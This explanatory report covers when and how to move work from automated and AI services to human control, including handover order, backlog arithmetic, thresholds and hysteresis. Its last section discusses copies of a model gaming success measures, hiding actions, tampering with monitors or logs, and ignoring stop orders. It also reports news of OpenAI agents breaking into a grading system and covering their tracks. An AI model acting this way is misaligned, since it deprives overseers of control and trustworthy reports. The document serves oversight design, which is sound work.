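Customers see failures that tests miss, but complaints also arrive when nothing unusual is wrong. Suppose the example service normally receives 20 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and one in 50 affected customers complains. A fault affecting 0.8% of its 16,800 daily tasks would add about three complaints, too few to notice on a single day, while a fault affecting 16% would add about 54.

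Those two percentages come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which describes three faults that made some of Claude's responses worse. On August 5, the company's systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on August 29 in how the company distributed requests increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Changes on August 25 and 26 introduced two more faults, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

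Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. It deployed a fix for the misdirected requests on September 4, after 30 days, and finished installing it on all platforms on September 18. It reversed the change behind the stray characters on September 2, after eight days. It reversed the change behind the third fault on one model on September 4 and on another on September 12.

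Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to one cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them to that day's routine change.

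The problem would also have been hard to detect with random spot checks. With 0.8% of requests affected, 373 checks are needed for a 95% chance of including even one affected request, and the response to it might not look wrong. At 16%, 18 checks are enough. Some users were affected more than others, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one request misdirected. Grouping complaints by user and server could reveal such a pattern when the overall average does not.

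Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Similar trouble recurred in March and April 2026 in Claude Code and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three separate changes, including a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. The company began investigating in early March but at first couldn't reproduce the problems in its tests or through its own staff's use. It fixed the last of them on April 20. One of the changes, an instruction to write shorter answers, had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop. Anthropic says specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find the faults.

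### Whether one incident predicts the next

A recent error may also be a warning of more to come. An agent that misreads a file can base its next steps on the mistake. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this with a *Hawkes process*, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In its simplest form, the rate at time t is

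μ + the sum of a × e^(−b(t − tᵢ)) over all past incidents

Here μ is the normal rate, tᵢ is the time of a past incident, a is the increase each incident causes, and b sets how quickly that increase fades. Suppose a unit normally has 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident adds 0.5 to the rate, fading with b = 1 per hour. The rate is 0.6 just after one incident and about 0.28 an hour later. Just after two incidents in quick succession, it is 1.1, or 11 times normal.

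Yan and colleagues tested whether such a history improves predictions on two sets of records. The first has 163 coding-agent sessions from five software projects, with 161 incidents. They fitted the model to 85 sessions and tested it on the other 78, which had 52 incidents. The second has 950 agent runs on test tasks, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. On both sets, the model predicted incidents better with the history than without it, and the 90% confidence intervals for the improvement excluded zero.

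The improvement was modest. For the timing of incidents in the coding sessions, the observed record became about 1.2 times as likely per incident. The analysis is described as exploratory because it came after the data had been examined and other versions of the model tried. With an earlier test set of 26 sessions, the 95% interval for the improvement in timing included zero. Only 23 of the 52 test incidents followed another in the same session, and the labels are provisional. Incidents may also cluster because a task is hard, without one causing the next.

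The paper's results on when people should take over come entirely from simulation. A program learned when to switch between a human-directed mode and an autonomous one, and it scored better than staying in either mode throughout. It used human direction more when the simulated incidents triggered others more strongly. In runs that began under AI control, the share of time under human direction rose from 0.9% at half the standard strength to 74% at one and a half times that strength. The share fell when human work became more expensive. The simulation assumes that human checking reduces further incidents, but the paper does not show how large that effect is in practice.

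An operator can use short-term clustering only if software detects incidents within minutes. In the coding sessions, the model's memory of an incident faded over periods of 0.8 to 3.2 minutes, so almost nothing remained after a quarter of an hour, but the silent failures in Wu's study took at least 13 hours to discover.

Where detection is that fast, the operator needs less further evidence after a recent incident. With p₂ = 0.05, the operator should normally wait for evidence that is about five times as likely with a fault as without one. If a run of incidents raises p₁ from 0.01 to 0.05, the required ratio falls to one, and any evidence that favours a fault justifies switching.

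## Moving the work to people and back

Once the evidence justifies a switch, the operator has to move the work without losing tasks, doing them twice or leaving nobody in charge. In the example from here on, the staff need 30 minutes to start.

### The order of a handover

A handover begins by keeping new work away from the failing system. On November 13, 2026, unstable network equipment disrupted radar and radio links at 17 of the 22 centres that direct long-distance air traffic in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide. According to Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained*, about 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and controllers and pilots landed them all safely. With no new departures, controllers had fewer aircraft to handle after each landing.

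The tasks in progress come next. Their average number is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each task takes. The example service receives 700 tasks an hour and each takes 36 seconds, so only seven are in progress on average, and the units that still work can finish theirs. If each task took an hour, 700 would be in progress, and the staff would need more than two hours to do them.

Tasks at a suspect unit need more care, because the unit may already have acted on a mistake. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a *rollback*, which returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint and carries out a compensating action for each change the agent has made since. This works only where such an action exists, as it does for a payment but not for a message that a customer has already read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety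 Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the environment an agent runs in responsible for undoing the agent's effects. That may be the company using the agent, the platform provider or both. If it is both, they should agree in advance who will undo what.

The people taking over need to know how far each task has got. *StructAgent* (2026), a design for agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, keeps a readable record of what the task still requires and counts a step as progress only after a separate check. A person can start from the last confirmed step without reading the whole history. Relying on the agent's own summary would be riskier, because agents often overstate what they have finished.

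Staff can complete only 300 of the 700 tasks that arrive each hour, so they should begin with the most urgent. If 200 of the 700 are urgent, 100 urgent tasks pile up during the 30 minutes of preparation. The staff clear them in the next hour while keeping up with new urgent ones, and from then on urgent tasks hardly wait. If the staff worked in order of arrival instead, an urgent task that came in four hours after the automation stopped would wait almost six hours.

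Finally, both sides have to confirm who is in control. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) attributes numerous accidents to misunderstandings about which pilot was flying. It recommends that the pilot handing over the controls say so aloud, the other acknowledge, and the first repeat the statement. It also recommends a visual check. A student returning the controls keeps flying until the instructor has claimed them. Similarly, Google's *Managing Incidents* tells engineers who are handing over to stay on the call until their successor has firmly accepted. Everyone else then learns who is in charge. It also allows only one team to change the system during an incident. In its invented example, a colleague trying to help makes an uncoordinated change that brings down the remaining servers.

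### The backlog, and how early to call people

If the automation stops at once, 350 tasks accumulate before the staff begin. After that, the backlog grows by 400 an hour. After t hours, where t is at least half an hour, it is

700t − 300(t − 0.5) = 400t + 150

This comes to 1,750 tasks after four hours and 3,350 after eight. The slow start accounts for only 150 of them, however long the outage lasts, and the rest come from the gap between demand and what staff can do.

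The operator can reduce the initial backlog by leaving the automation on until the staff confirm they are ready. If six units have stopped, the other four complete 200 tasks in those 30 minutes, and the staff start with a backlog of 150 instead of 350. If the six are failing silently, they produce 210 wrong results in the same time, so stopping at once may be better.

The preparation time also affects how early the operator must call people. If staff need s hours to prepare and a unit fails every x hours, the operator should call them about s/x units above the threshold. When failures are independent, a preparation time of 30 minutes hardly matters, but a spreading fault might take down a unit every ten minutes. To have staff ready when three units are left, the operator then has to call them when six are left, or nine if they need an hour to prepare.

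### Giving people only the riskiest tasks

The operator may not have to move all the work to people. Suppose all the units still work, but a faulty update makes them get 10% of their tasks wrong. A risk score picks out 300 tasks an hour with an error rate of 20%, which leaves 400 with a rate of 2.5%. If staff make no errors, the hourly results are as follows.

| Who does the work | Right | Wrong | Undone |
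|---|---|---|---|
| Automation does everything | 630 | 70 | 0 |
| Staff take the 300 riskiest tasks | 690 | 10 | 0 |
| Staff take 300 tasks at random | 660 | 40 | 0 |
| Staff do everything they can | 300 | 0 | 400 |

Moving only the riskiest tasks to people is better than moving all of them, unless one wrong result does more harm than 39 correct ones do good. If the risk score can't tell risky tasks from safe ones, that threshold falls to nine. The case for a partial switch therefore depends on how accurate the score is, and the score may come from the same model that has started to fail.

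Even a good score can mislead the operator over time. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) point out that when software chooses which posts people review, people see only a selected sample. In the example, nobody would notice if the error rate among the 400 low-risk tasks rose. Sending staff a few of those tasks at random would reveal the increase.

Risky tasks may also take longer. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, model a chatbot that passes whatever it can't resolve to a human agent. For each type of task, let λ be the number that arrive per hour, p the share that the automation resolves, and μ the number that the staff could complete per hour if they did nothing else. The staff can keep up only if the sum over all types of

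λ(1 − p) / μ

is at most 1. Suppose 500 of the example's 700 hourly tasks are easy and 200 are hard, and that the staff can complete 500 easy or 150 hard ones an hour. On the normal mix, this gives the usual 300. If the automation resolves 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, 170 are left, and they take up 90% of the staff's time. If it then resolves only 20% of the hard ones, 210 are left, and the sum is 1.17. A team that can handle 300 ordinary tasks an hour can't handle these 210.

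### How the bar for human review should move

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, work out which tasks to send to people when both the queue and the AI's reliability vary. Each task arrives with a risk score s between 0 and 1. The AI is in some reliability state θ, and q tasks are waiting for people or being reviewed. Leaving a task to the AI has an expected cost c(s, θ), which rises with the score and as the AI becomes less reliable. Sending it to a person costs a fee f, and it also delays the tasks that come later. If V(q, θ) is the lowest expected future cost, the best policy sends a task to people when

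c(s, θ) ≥ f + V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)

The difference between the two values of V is the cost of making the queue one task longer. Wang and Rachev prove that this cost never falls as the queue grows, so the risk score needed for human review goes up. People then review fewer moderately risky tasks and have time for the riskiest ones.

Their simulation uses a fee of 2 and an AI cost of 50s² in normal conditions, which doubles to 100s² when the AI becomes less reliable. For three queue costs, the next table gives the resulting thresholds and the share of tasks that people would receive with the simulation's distribution of scores. To keep the comparison simple, the table uses the same queue cost in both states.

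| Cost of one more task in the queue | Threshold, normal AI | Threshold, less reliable AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 (66% of tasks) | 0.14 (80%) |
| 6 | 0.40 (23%) | 0.28 (46%) |
| 16 | 0.60 (4%) | 0.42 (20%) |

A less reliable AI also raises the queue cost, because more tasks will need people later, and this pushes the threshold back up. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls if the extra cost of AI errors outweighs the extra queue cost for every possible score. Their simulation probably doesn't meet that condition, since a task with a score of zero has no extra error cost. The simulated threshold falls anyway, so the condition seems stricter than necessary.

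No threshold helps if there is simply too much risky work. For each state θ, let r(θ) be the number of tasks per hour that the operator's safety limit doesn't allow the AI to decide, and π(θ) the share of time spent in that state. A team of m people who each complete μ tasks an hour can meet the safety limit and keep the average queue finite if

the sum of π(θ) × r(θ) over all states < m × μ

If the sum is greater than m × μ, every policy either breaks the safety limit or lets the queue grow indefinitely. Suppose the safety limit in the example requires sending people 210 tasks an hour in normal conditions and 560 when the AI is less reliable. If the AI is less reliable 20% of the time, the average is 280 tasks an hour, just under the 300 that the staff can handle. At 30%, the average is 315, and the queue keeps growing. The average reaches 300 when the AI is less reliable about 26% of the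 time.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee short waits. Ten hours of lower reliability add 2,600 tasks to the queue, and at 90 an hour the staff need 29 hours to clear them. Wang and Rachev see only two remedies once the limit is exceeded, which are adding people or reducing demand. NATS reduced demand in 2023 by limiting flights.

In the paper's simulation, ten tasks a minute arrive for five reviewers, who can complete six a minute between them (the paper prints 7.5). The cost was 58.4 with a fixed threshold, 27.0 with one that responded only to the queue, and 26.1 with the full policy, which also responded to reliability. Most of the reduction therefore came from responding to the queue, although responding to reliability as well cut severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%. The fixed threshold is a weak comparison because it left the reviewers with an average of only 0.22 tasks. If the costs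 are per minute, as they appear to be, a standard queueing formula gives about 24 for a fixed threshold of 0.31, slightly less than the supposedly optimal full policy. The simulation is therefore poor evidence that a moving threshold does much better than a well-chosen fixed one.

The model also assumes that reviewers never tire or make mistakes, that the operator always knows how reliable the AI is, and that human corrections don't improve the AI. The second assumption is the most doubtful, since people have sometimes taken weeks to notice silent failures.

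Whatever the threshold, some tasks may wait too long for a person. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, requires software to treat an action as refused if nobody can review it while it is still reversible. If a refund becomes final after two hours, but the staff need two hours and 20 minutes to clear the 700 tasks ahead of it, the agent shouldn't issue it. Refusing can also cause harm, as Waymo's stalled taxis showed.

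### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose the number of working units over a day goes 8, 7, 6, 7, 6, 7, 8, 7, 6, 7, 8, 9. An operator who moves the work to staff when fewer than seven units are working, and back to the system when seven are, makes three handovers and three returns. An operator who uses *hysteresis* requires the system to be in a better state to return to it than to leave it. If the operator waits for nine working units before returning, the same day has one handover and one return.

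Frequent switching can stop the work. If the seventh unit alternately passes and fails its health check every ten minutes, and the automation needs ten minutes to restart, a single threshold switches control six times an hour and neither the automation nor the people finish a task. A milder form occurred during the October 2025 AWS outage, when health checks alternated between failing and passing because the network settings of new servers had not yet propagated. The system kept removing working equipment and putting it back. This overloaded the health checks, which set off automatic switching that took more capacity out of service. Engineers turned off the automatic switching at 9:36 a.m. and turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., after the servers had recovered.

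The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the error in the measurement. *Eureka* (2026), a design for AI research agents that choose between a general and a specialised way of working, treats the measured benefit of switching as the true benefit plus noise. With a single threshold, small errors can cause repeated switching. In the example, if the count of working units can be off by one, seven working units may appear as six, seven or eight. A rule that returns to automation at eight could then switch back and forth even though the number of working units stays the same. Nine is the lowest return point that prevents this.

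Returning to automation with nine units working also leaves spare capacity to clear the backlog from the manual period, while returning with seven leaves none. But waiting for nine means a much longer period of manual operation. The table uses the earlier assumptions of independent failures, 90 hours of running between failures and ten hours of repair.

| Return to automation at | Handovers a year | Average time on manual | Hours on manual a year |
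|---|---|---|---|
| 7 units | 39 | 2.9 hours | 112 |
| 8 units | 31 | 6.9 hours | 216 |
| 9 units | 28 | 13.8 hours | 391 |

If the service returns to automatic operation when seven units work, there is a 27% chance that it will switch back to manual before nine work. Waiting for nine prevents those repeats but adds about 26 hours of manual work for each handover avoided. The extra work is not worthwhile if failed units merely stop and the operator can count them exactly. Waiting makes sense if the count is unreliable, the handover is dangerous, or the operator doubts that the repaired units will last.

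A *minimum waiting time* limits switching more directly. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) studies software that chooses among several controllers for a machine. A disturbance may first grow by a factor κ under a new controller and then shrink by a factor ρ at each step. To keep the machine within bounds, the software must stay with each controller for more than

log κ / log(1/ρ)

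steps. With κ = 3 and ρ = 0.8, that means at least five. In the example, the disturbance is the initial backlog of 350 tasks, which ten units need 70 minutes to clear. If the operator switches more often than that, the backlogs add up.

*Gain-Scheduling Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Nonlinear Systems with Linearized Operating Regions* (2025) notes, however, that a waiting time can delay a necessary switch. The waiting time in that paper blocks only a return to the state the system has just left. An operator could go further and apply the wait only to the return to automation, so that it never delays a switch away from units that are doing damage.

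*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a gap between thresholds alone can guarantee a minimum time between switches, because in its model the score used to decide when to switch takes time to cross the gap. A count of working units can cross the gap immediately, since a common-cause failure can take it from ten to zero at once, so a service that uses this count needs a separate waiting time between switches.

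### When neither side should take over

Two papers from August 2026 derive such a gap from the cost of switching. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, consider a person and an automated system that share control of a machine and have the same goal. Let v be the expected future cost with the automation in control, minus the expected future cost with the person in control. Let h be the person's cost of switching and a the automation's. If the person has control, handing over saves money only if the automation is better by at least both costs:

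v ≤ −(h + a)

If the automation has control, the person can try to override it, which costs h and succeeds with probability p. The expected saving is pv, so the attempt is worthwhile only if

v ≥ h / p

Between these two limits, whoever has control should keep it. The upper limit holds if p is at least h / (h + a). When p is lower, an agreed handover results in a smaller loss than an attempted override. The paper compares these two options with each other but not with leaving the automation in control. Adding that comparison puts the upper limit at h + a.

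Suppose that in the ten-unit service h is worth 350 tasks, a is worth 150, and an override succeeds 90% of the time. The limits are then −500 and 389. When two units remain, staff complete 100 more tasks an hour than the units do, so staff should take over only if the fault will probably last about four hours or longer. When nine units are working, they complete 400 more of the new tasks an hour than staff do, so returning the work is worthwhile if those units will keep running for at least 75 minutes.

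The companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), simulated a drone descending to a set height. Its switching rule had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for permanent human control and 45.6 for permanent automation. A rule with a single threshold on the drone's error did worst, at 55.3. Banik and Hovakimyan blame unnecessary switches, but the single-threshold rule switched only 0.92 times on average, compared with 1.8 times for their own rule. It seems more likely that the single-threshold rule switched at the wrong moments.

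The rule can be only slightly better than leaving the human or the automation, whichever performs better, permanently in control. In a simulated lane-keeping task in *Flip-Team*, it lowered the worst-case cost by 19% compared with permanent automation but by only about 1% compared with permanent human control. Neither paper tested real people, and both simulations assumed that p was known. The companion paper interprets p as the person's inclination to step in and suggests estimating it from past interventions. If p is too low, the operator should alert the person or make taking over easier instead of counting on an override.

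### Fallbacks in stages

The Singapore Consensus recommends matching the intervention to the seriousness of the problem, from slowing or pausing an agent, to isolating it, to shutting it down. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, a 2025 proposal for city systems, also divides the authority to intervene into levels.

| Who decides | On what grounds | For how long |
|---|---|---|
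| Duty engineers | Immediate risk to safety or to the system | Up to 4 hours |
| A municipal controller | Measures of fairness, accessibility or service cross agreed limits | Up to 72 hours |
| A civic board with community members | Serious, persistent or systemic harm | Up to 30 days |

Engineers can act before they have all the evidence, but only briefly. At every level, they may use only fallbacks they have already tested in drills and simulations. In a simulated street grid, a fallback with fixed signal timings and a walk phase in every cycle cut the median pedestrian wait from 90 to 56 seconds and added six seconds to the average vehicle delay. The data were synthetic, so the result shows only that a simple fallback need not be much worse for traffic.

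These limits set a maximum time in the fallback, whereas hysteresis and waiting times set a minimum. The maximum keeps a temporary measure from becoming permanent through neglect. When that time runs out, the operator should review the situation before any return to automation, because the fault may still be there.

### Giving the work back

Before restoring the automation, the operator needs to know enough about the cause to avoid failed restarts like those at NATS in 2023. After its 2025 outage, AWS turned off the faulty automation worldwide and said it would fix the defect and add protections before turning it back on. The operator doesn't always need a complete explanation. According to Chicago Crusader's *Flights resume after four-hour nationwide shutdown* (2026), the FAA let flights resume after testing its systems for stability, while officials were still working out the details of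 the failure.

The operator also has to update the units on what happened while they were off. The AWS outage began when a delayed program overwrote a newer plan with an old one, because it had checked the plan's age too early. Similarly, a unit that resumes where it stopped might repeat a refund that staff have already issued. Staff should enter their completed work before the units restart, and each unit should check a task's current state before acting on it.

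The automation can then run in *shadow mode*, where it processes copies of real tasks but its output has no effect. The urban-control proposal uses such trials before a system first goes live, and they work equally well for a return. Each unit in the example can process 100 of the staff's 300 tasks an hour, so it takes about 40 minutes to collect the 65 results needed to tell a 2% error rate from a 10% one. When a unit's result differs from a person's, someone has to find out which is wrong. Shadow mode can't show how the units behave when their output affects customers and other systems, so the operator should restore real work in steps.

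The next table shows a return to automation after four hours of manual operation, with a backlog of 1,750 tasks. The assumptions are that staff keep working throughout and that other people do the checking.

| Hour | Who does real work | Capacity | Backlog at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff and one unit | 400 | 2,050 |
| 2 | Staff and three units | 600 | 2,150 |
| 3 | Staff and six units | 900 | 1,950 |
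| 4 | Staff and nine units | 1,200 | 1,450 |

Returning the units in stages clears the backlog in 6.9 hours, compared with 3.5 if all nine return at once. But if the units still get a tenth of their tasks wrong, the staged return produces ten wrong results in the first hour instead of 90.

Each step should depend on evidence, and the operator should be ready to reverse it. During the US government shutdown of November 2025, the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 large airports because it was short of air traffic controllers. The Independent's *FAA lifts order slashing flights* reports that the cut began at 4% and rose to 6%. The agency dropped a planned increase to 10% as controllers returned, eased the cut to 3%, and lifted it the following Monday after reviewing safety trends and staffing.

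It helps to keep the staff on after the automation returns, because nine units alone would need almost nine hours to clear the 1,750 tasks. The operator should also release old tasks gradually. If each unit crashes above 110 tasks an hour, nine units can take at most 990 an hour, and releasing the whole backlog at once would crash them again. Giving new tasks priority keeps new customers from waiting behind the backlog. AWS relaxed its limits on incoming requests over nearly two and a half hours, and it plans to make one of its systems accept less work as its queue grows.

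Some of a backlog comes from limits on people and equipment rather than on computing capacity. The FAA lifted its ground stop on a Friday evening, but airlines still cancelled or delayed more than 11,500 flights that Sunday. Aircraft and crews were in the wrong cities, and federal limits on working hours kept many crews from flying late to catch up.

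## Switching AI systems to human-only control

An AI service often runs many copies of one model. Suppose the ten units in the example are copies of a language model that decides refund requests for an online shop, all with the same training and instructions. The method from the earlier sections still applies, but some of its assumptions change. One copy's behavior is now evidence about the other nine. A failing copy might also interfere with the switch to human control, and staff may be able to do only a small part of the AI's work.

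### What one misbehaving copy reveals about the others

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has a flaw that makes each copy misbehave on a given day with probability 0.5. Without the flaw, each copy still misbehaves with probability 0.01, for instance because of a garbled request. Let a be the first of these probabilities and b the second. If j of n copies misbehave on the same day, the odds of a shared flaw are

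prior odds × (a / b)^j × ((1 − a) / (1 − b))^(n − j)

The prior odds of a flaw are 0.02 / 0.98. Each misbehaving copy multiplies these odds by 50, and each copy that behaves well roughly halves them. If one copy out of ten misbehaves, the chance of a flaw falls from 2% to 0.2%, because the nine good copies outweigh the bad one. With two misbehaving copies, the chance rises to 18%, and with three, to 96%.

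The count is therefore a test of the model as well as a measure of capacity. If three copies misbehave on the same day, the other seven probably have the same flaw, and isolating the three does not remove it from the rest.

The number of misbehaving copies that justifies switching depends on how much harm each wrong result does. Suppose that a flawed model gets half of its 700 hourly tasks wrong, and that each wrong result undoes the value of h correct ones. Switching to staff loses 400 tasks an hour if the model is sound and gains the equivalent of 350h − 50 correct tasks an hour if it is flawed. With h = 1, switching is justified once the chance of a flaw exceeds 57%, which takes three misbehaving copies. With h = 9, the chance must exceed 11%, which takes two. With h = 1,000, it must exceed only about 0.1%, and one misbehaving copy is enough even if the other nine look sound. By comparison,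 the threshold allowed seven failures out of ten when the operator could isolate every failed unit and the failures were independent.

An operator who switches to human-only control once two copies misbehave would switch unnecessarily about 1.6 times a year if the model is sound, and would miss a flaw on 1.1% of the days when it is present. Waiting for a third misbehaving copy reduces unnecessary switches to one every 24 years but increases the share of days on which a flaw is missed to 5.5%.

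The 0.2% figure for one misbehaving copy applies only after someone has checked the other nine and found them sound. Before those checks, the chance of a flaw is 51%. If staff review the day's records of four other copies and find them all sound, the chance drops to 6%. The first incident is therefore a reason to check the other copies quickly, and perhaps to hold their riskier actions until the checks are done.

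The next table shows how the chance of a flaw changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | One copy misbehaves | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 18% | 96% |
| Prior chance of a flaw is 0.2% | 0.02% | 2% | 68% |
| Prior chance of a flaw is 10% | 1.2% | 54% | 99% |
| The flaw makes each copy misbehave with probability 0.2 | 6% | 60% | 97% |
| That probability is unknown, and all values are equally likely | 2% | 31% | 94% |
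| Sound copies misbehave with probability 0.05 | 0.06% | 1.2% | 19% |

The result depends most on how often sound copies misbehave, which the operator can measure. It also depends on the period over which the operator counts misbehaving copies. At a rate of 1% a day, about a quarter of sound copies will misbehave at least once in a month, so three misbehaving copies in a month are weak evidence that the model is at fault, but three in a day are strong evidence. The operator also cannot apply the threshold to a larger service as a percentage. With 100 copies and an unknown flaw, seven misbehaving copies already give a 76% chance that the model is at fault.

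The formula also assumes that sound copies misbehave independently, which is false when something outside the model affects them all. Suppose a malicious document in a shared folder is as likely as a flaw in the model and would have the same effect. After three copies misbehave, there is a 49% chance of a flaw and a 49% chance of a malicious document. The operator can tell the two apart by running a copy without the document and giving the document to a different model. Copies that read one another's work can also misbehave together without a shared flaw, and three incidents are then hardly stronger evidence of a flaw than one.

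### Lost service, poor work and misaligned behaviour

A copy that stops responding, perhaps because its server has crashed, leaves work undone but does no other damage. Its failure is also weak evidence about whether the other copies' answers are right. Isolating the failed copy is appropriate in this case, and the lenient threshold based on capacity still applies.

An incompetent copy attempts the task and gets it wrong. The break-even rule for silent failures applies, and its threshold depends on h. Such errors often concentrate in one type of task, and because all the copies share the weakness, the operator can stop assigning that type to any of them. For example, if the model misreads refund requests that involve two currencies, and these are a tenth of the work, staff can take over those 70 tasks an hour while the copies do the rest.

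*Misaligned behaviour* means that an AI pursues something other than what its operator wants, for example by gaming the measure of its success or hiding what it has done. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into the system that was grading them, though nobody had asked them to. In Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says that roughly 700 OpenAI agents carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks.

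If copies can hide what they do, good behaviour is much weaker evidence that they are sound. Suppose a flawed copy visibly misbehaves on only one day in 20 instead of one in two. If all ten copies behave well for a day, the chance of a flaw falls from 2% to 1.3%, compared with 0.002% in the original example. If one copy misbehaves and the other nine pass their checks, the chance still rises from 2% to 7%.

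Harm from a misaligned copy is also harder to limit. An incompetent copy spoils the tasks it receives, but a misaligned copy with access to payments and records could do damage well outside its tasks and alter the records that the operator uses to count failures. Both reasons support a strict threshold, under which one misaligned copy is enough to switch off all ten.

The drawback is false alarms. If each sound copy has a 0.01 chance of breaking some rule on a given day, a service that switches at the first breach will do so 35 times a year. The operator can avoid this by switching at the first breach only for acts that a sound copy would almost never commit, such as deleting a log, tampering with a monitor or continuing after an order to stop. If a sound copy does one of these things once in 10,000 days, the service would switch wrongly about once in 2.7 years. One confirmed case would put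 the chance of a shared flaw at 87%, even if the flaw shows on only one day in 20.

Staff can't always tell at first which kind of failure they are seeing. A copy that reports a refund it never made may have misread a reply from the payment system or covered up a mistake. It is safer to apply the stricter rule until someone has compared the copy's report with the payment records.

### A switch that does not need the AI's cooperation

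An operator could switch an AI off by telling it to stop, and developers are trying to make models that comply. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, would require them to accept interruption and shutdown. But according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*, Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and acknowledges that models may behave differently in ambiguous or novel situations. An emergency involving a misaligned model is such a situation, so a switch that relies on the model's obedience is most likely to fail when the operator most needs it.

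The operator should instead cut off something that the AI doesn't control. In the refund service, the copies can pay customers only with keys that the payment system issues, so cancelling those keys stops all payments, whatever the copies do. The operator can then block the copies' network access and shut down the programs that run them. A copy's own message that it has stopped is not enough, so the operator should also check the payment records to confirm that no more refunds are going out.

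Everything that supports the switch also has to be independent of the AI system. If another copy of the same model watches for misbehaviour, one flaw may disable both the service and the alarm. The copies also shouldn't have permission to start new copies, issue access keys or edit the switching rules. A drill can test these limits by cancelling the copies' keys while they have work in progress and instructions to finish it.

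CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, describes a switch with several parts. One immediately shuts down the AI component, for example by turning off an automated driving system and disconnecting it from the internet. Another returns the system to its state before the AI's decision. A third, called a guard, allows the AI to start only under conditions set in advance. In one example, a self-driving minibus from the Chinese company Baidu, a staff member can switch to manual driving by pressing the brake.

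CSIRO warns that the result of switching depends heavily on the quality of the non-AI parts, and that repeated switching can harm a real-time system's performance. Stopping abruptly can also leave work half done. The refund service avoids this if the payment system completes each refund in full or not at all.

### When people can do only a small part of the work

In the example, staff can complete 300 of the 700 tasks that arrive each hour, or 43%. In a service that has developed around AI, staff may be able to complete a far smaller share.

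Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave some indication of the gap when it prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Average daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

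If engineers without Claude returned to their 2024 pace, they would produce about 2% of the present volume of code. The figure could be higher, since they would no longer spend much of their time directing and reviewing Claude, or lower, since they would be working on a large body of code they did not write. Volume is also a poor measure of useful work. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't define a contribution or state how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes.

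The share of work that staff can do manually can also shrink quickly. Business Standard reports that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. A company that measured its manual fallback at the start of such a year could find by autumn that staff working at the same speed covered a much smaller share of the work.

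If staff in the example could complete only 2% of demand, or 14 tasks an hour, a rule based on capacity alone would keep the automation running until the last copy stopped. The threshold changes much less when failures are harmful. With h = 9, the operator should switch once the chance of a flaw exceeds 20%, compared with 11% when staff could complete 300 tasks an hour, which raises the number of misbehaving copies required from two to three. Having almost no fallback is therefore a weak reason to tolerate a model that does serious damage, although the service would nearly stop after the switch.

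Some work can wait. If Anthropic switched Claude off for a day, new features would arrive later, and the engineers could concentrate on urgent repairs. A hospital or a power company can postpone less of its work, so it needs an option between full automation and human-only control.

### Older models, other suppliers and simpler software

The closest substitute is usually the previous version of the same model. Suppose it gets 5% of the 700 tasks wrong. With h = 9, its hourly output is worth 350 correct tasks, more than the 300 that staff completed in the original example. Switching to it is justified once the chance of a flaw in the new version exceeds 10%, so two misbehaving copies are again enough to justify the switch.

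That calculation assumes that the older version doesn't have the flaw. If it has a 50% chance of having the flaw, and would then do as much damage as the new one, the limit rises to 18.2%, just above the 17.8% that two misbehaving copies imply. An older version is therefore a good fallback when the trouble began with an update, but a poor one if nobody knows how long the flaw has been there.

A model from another supplier is less likely to share a flaw, though models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. The second model needs its own instructions and tests, which the operator has to keep up to date while the model is idle. Simple software with fixed rules can do only routine work, but it can't develop a language model's faults. In the refund service, such a program could pay any refund under $30 once the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel.

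| Fallback | If copies stop | If copies do poor work | If copies are misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version of the model | Helps if the fault came with the update or the old version has its own servers | Helps if the fault came with the update | Risky, since it may share the flaw |
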